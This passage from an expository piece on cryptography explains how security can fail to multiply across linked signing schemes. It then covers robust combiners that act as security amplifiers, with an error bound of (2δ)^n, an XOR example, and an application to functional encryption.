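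The other construction uses programs that sign messages, each with its own secret key. The attacker passes specially designed messages between the programs for them to sign, and their responses together produce one hard problem. Each program is designed to reveal its key to anyone who presents the solution, so solving that one problem breaks them all. Every program follows its specification exactly, like the clerks who carried out an attacker's calculation one step at a time.

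Dodis and colleagues designed these schemes to fail, and a chance of $2^{-100}$ is no practical danger. But their results show that security doesn't always multiply across independently created members, because the attacker may be able to link them.

More recent work identifies conditions under which combining does help. A robust combiner builds one secure scheme from several candidates, provided that enough of them are secure. An amplifier starts with candidates that are all slightly insecure. Applebaum, Bitansky and Geier (2026), in *Security Amplification via Robust Indistinguishability Combiners*, proved that a broad class of combiners also work as amplifiers. In the simplest case, one good candidate among $n$ is enough for the combiner, and the behaviour of each candidate is within a statistical distance $\delta$ of ideal. The error of the combination is then at most

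$$(2\delta)^n$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and ten candidates, this is about one in ten million. The theorem requires $\delta$ to be less than one half, and a simple example shows why. Suppose each candidate produces a string of random bits, except that the first bit is always 0. A common way to combine strings is to add the bits in each position and keep only whether the total is odd or even. If even one string is completely random, so is the result, however flawed the others are. But if every string starts with 0, so does the result, no matter how many strings are combined.

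Applebaum and colleagues used their theorem to strengthen functional encryption, which lets someone compute a chosen function of encrypted data without seeing the data. Researchers thought this problem was solved until someone found a gap that invalidated all the earlier proofs. But when security rests on computational difficulty, the new theorem covers only combinations that use each candidate once, so it doesn't directly cover attackers who can query the members repeatedly and adapt to their answers.
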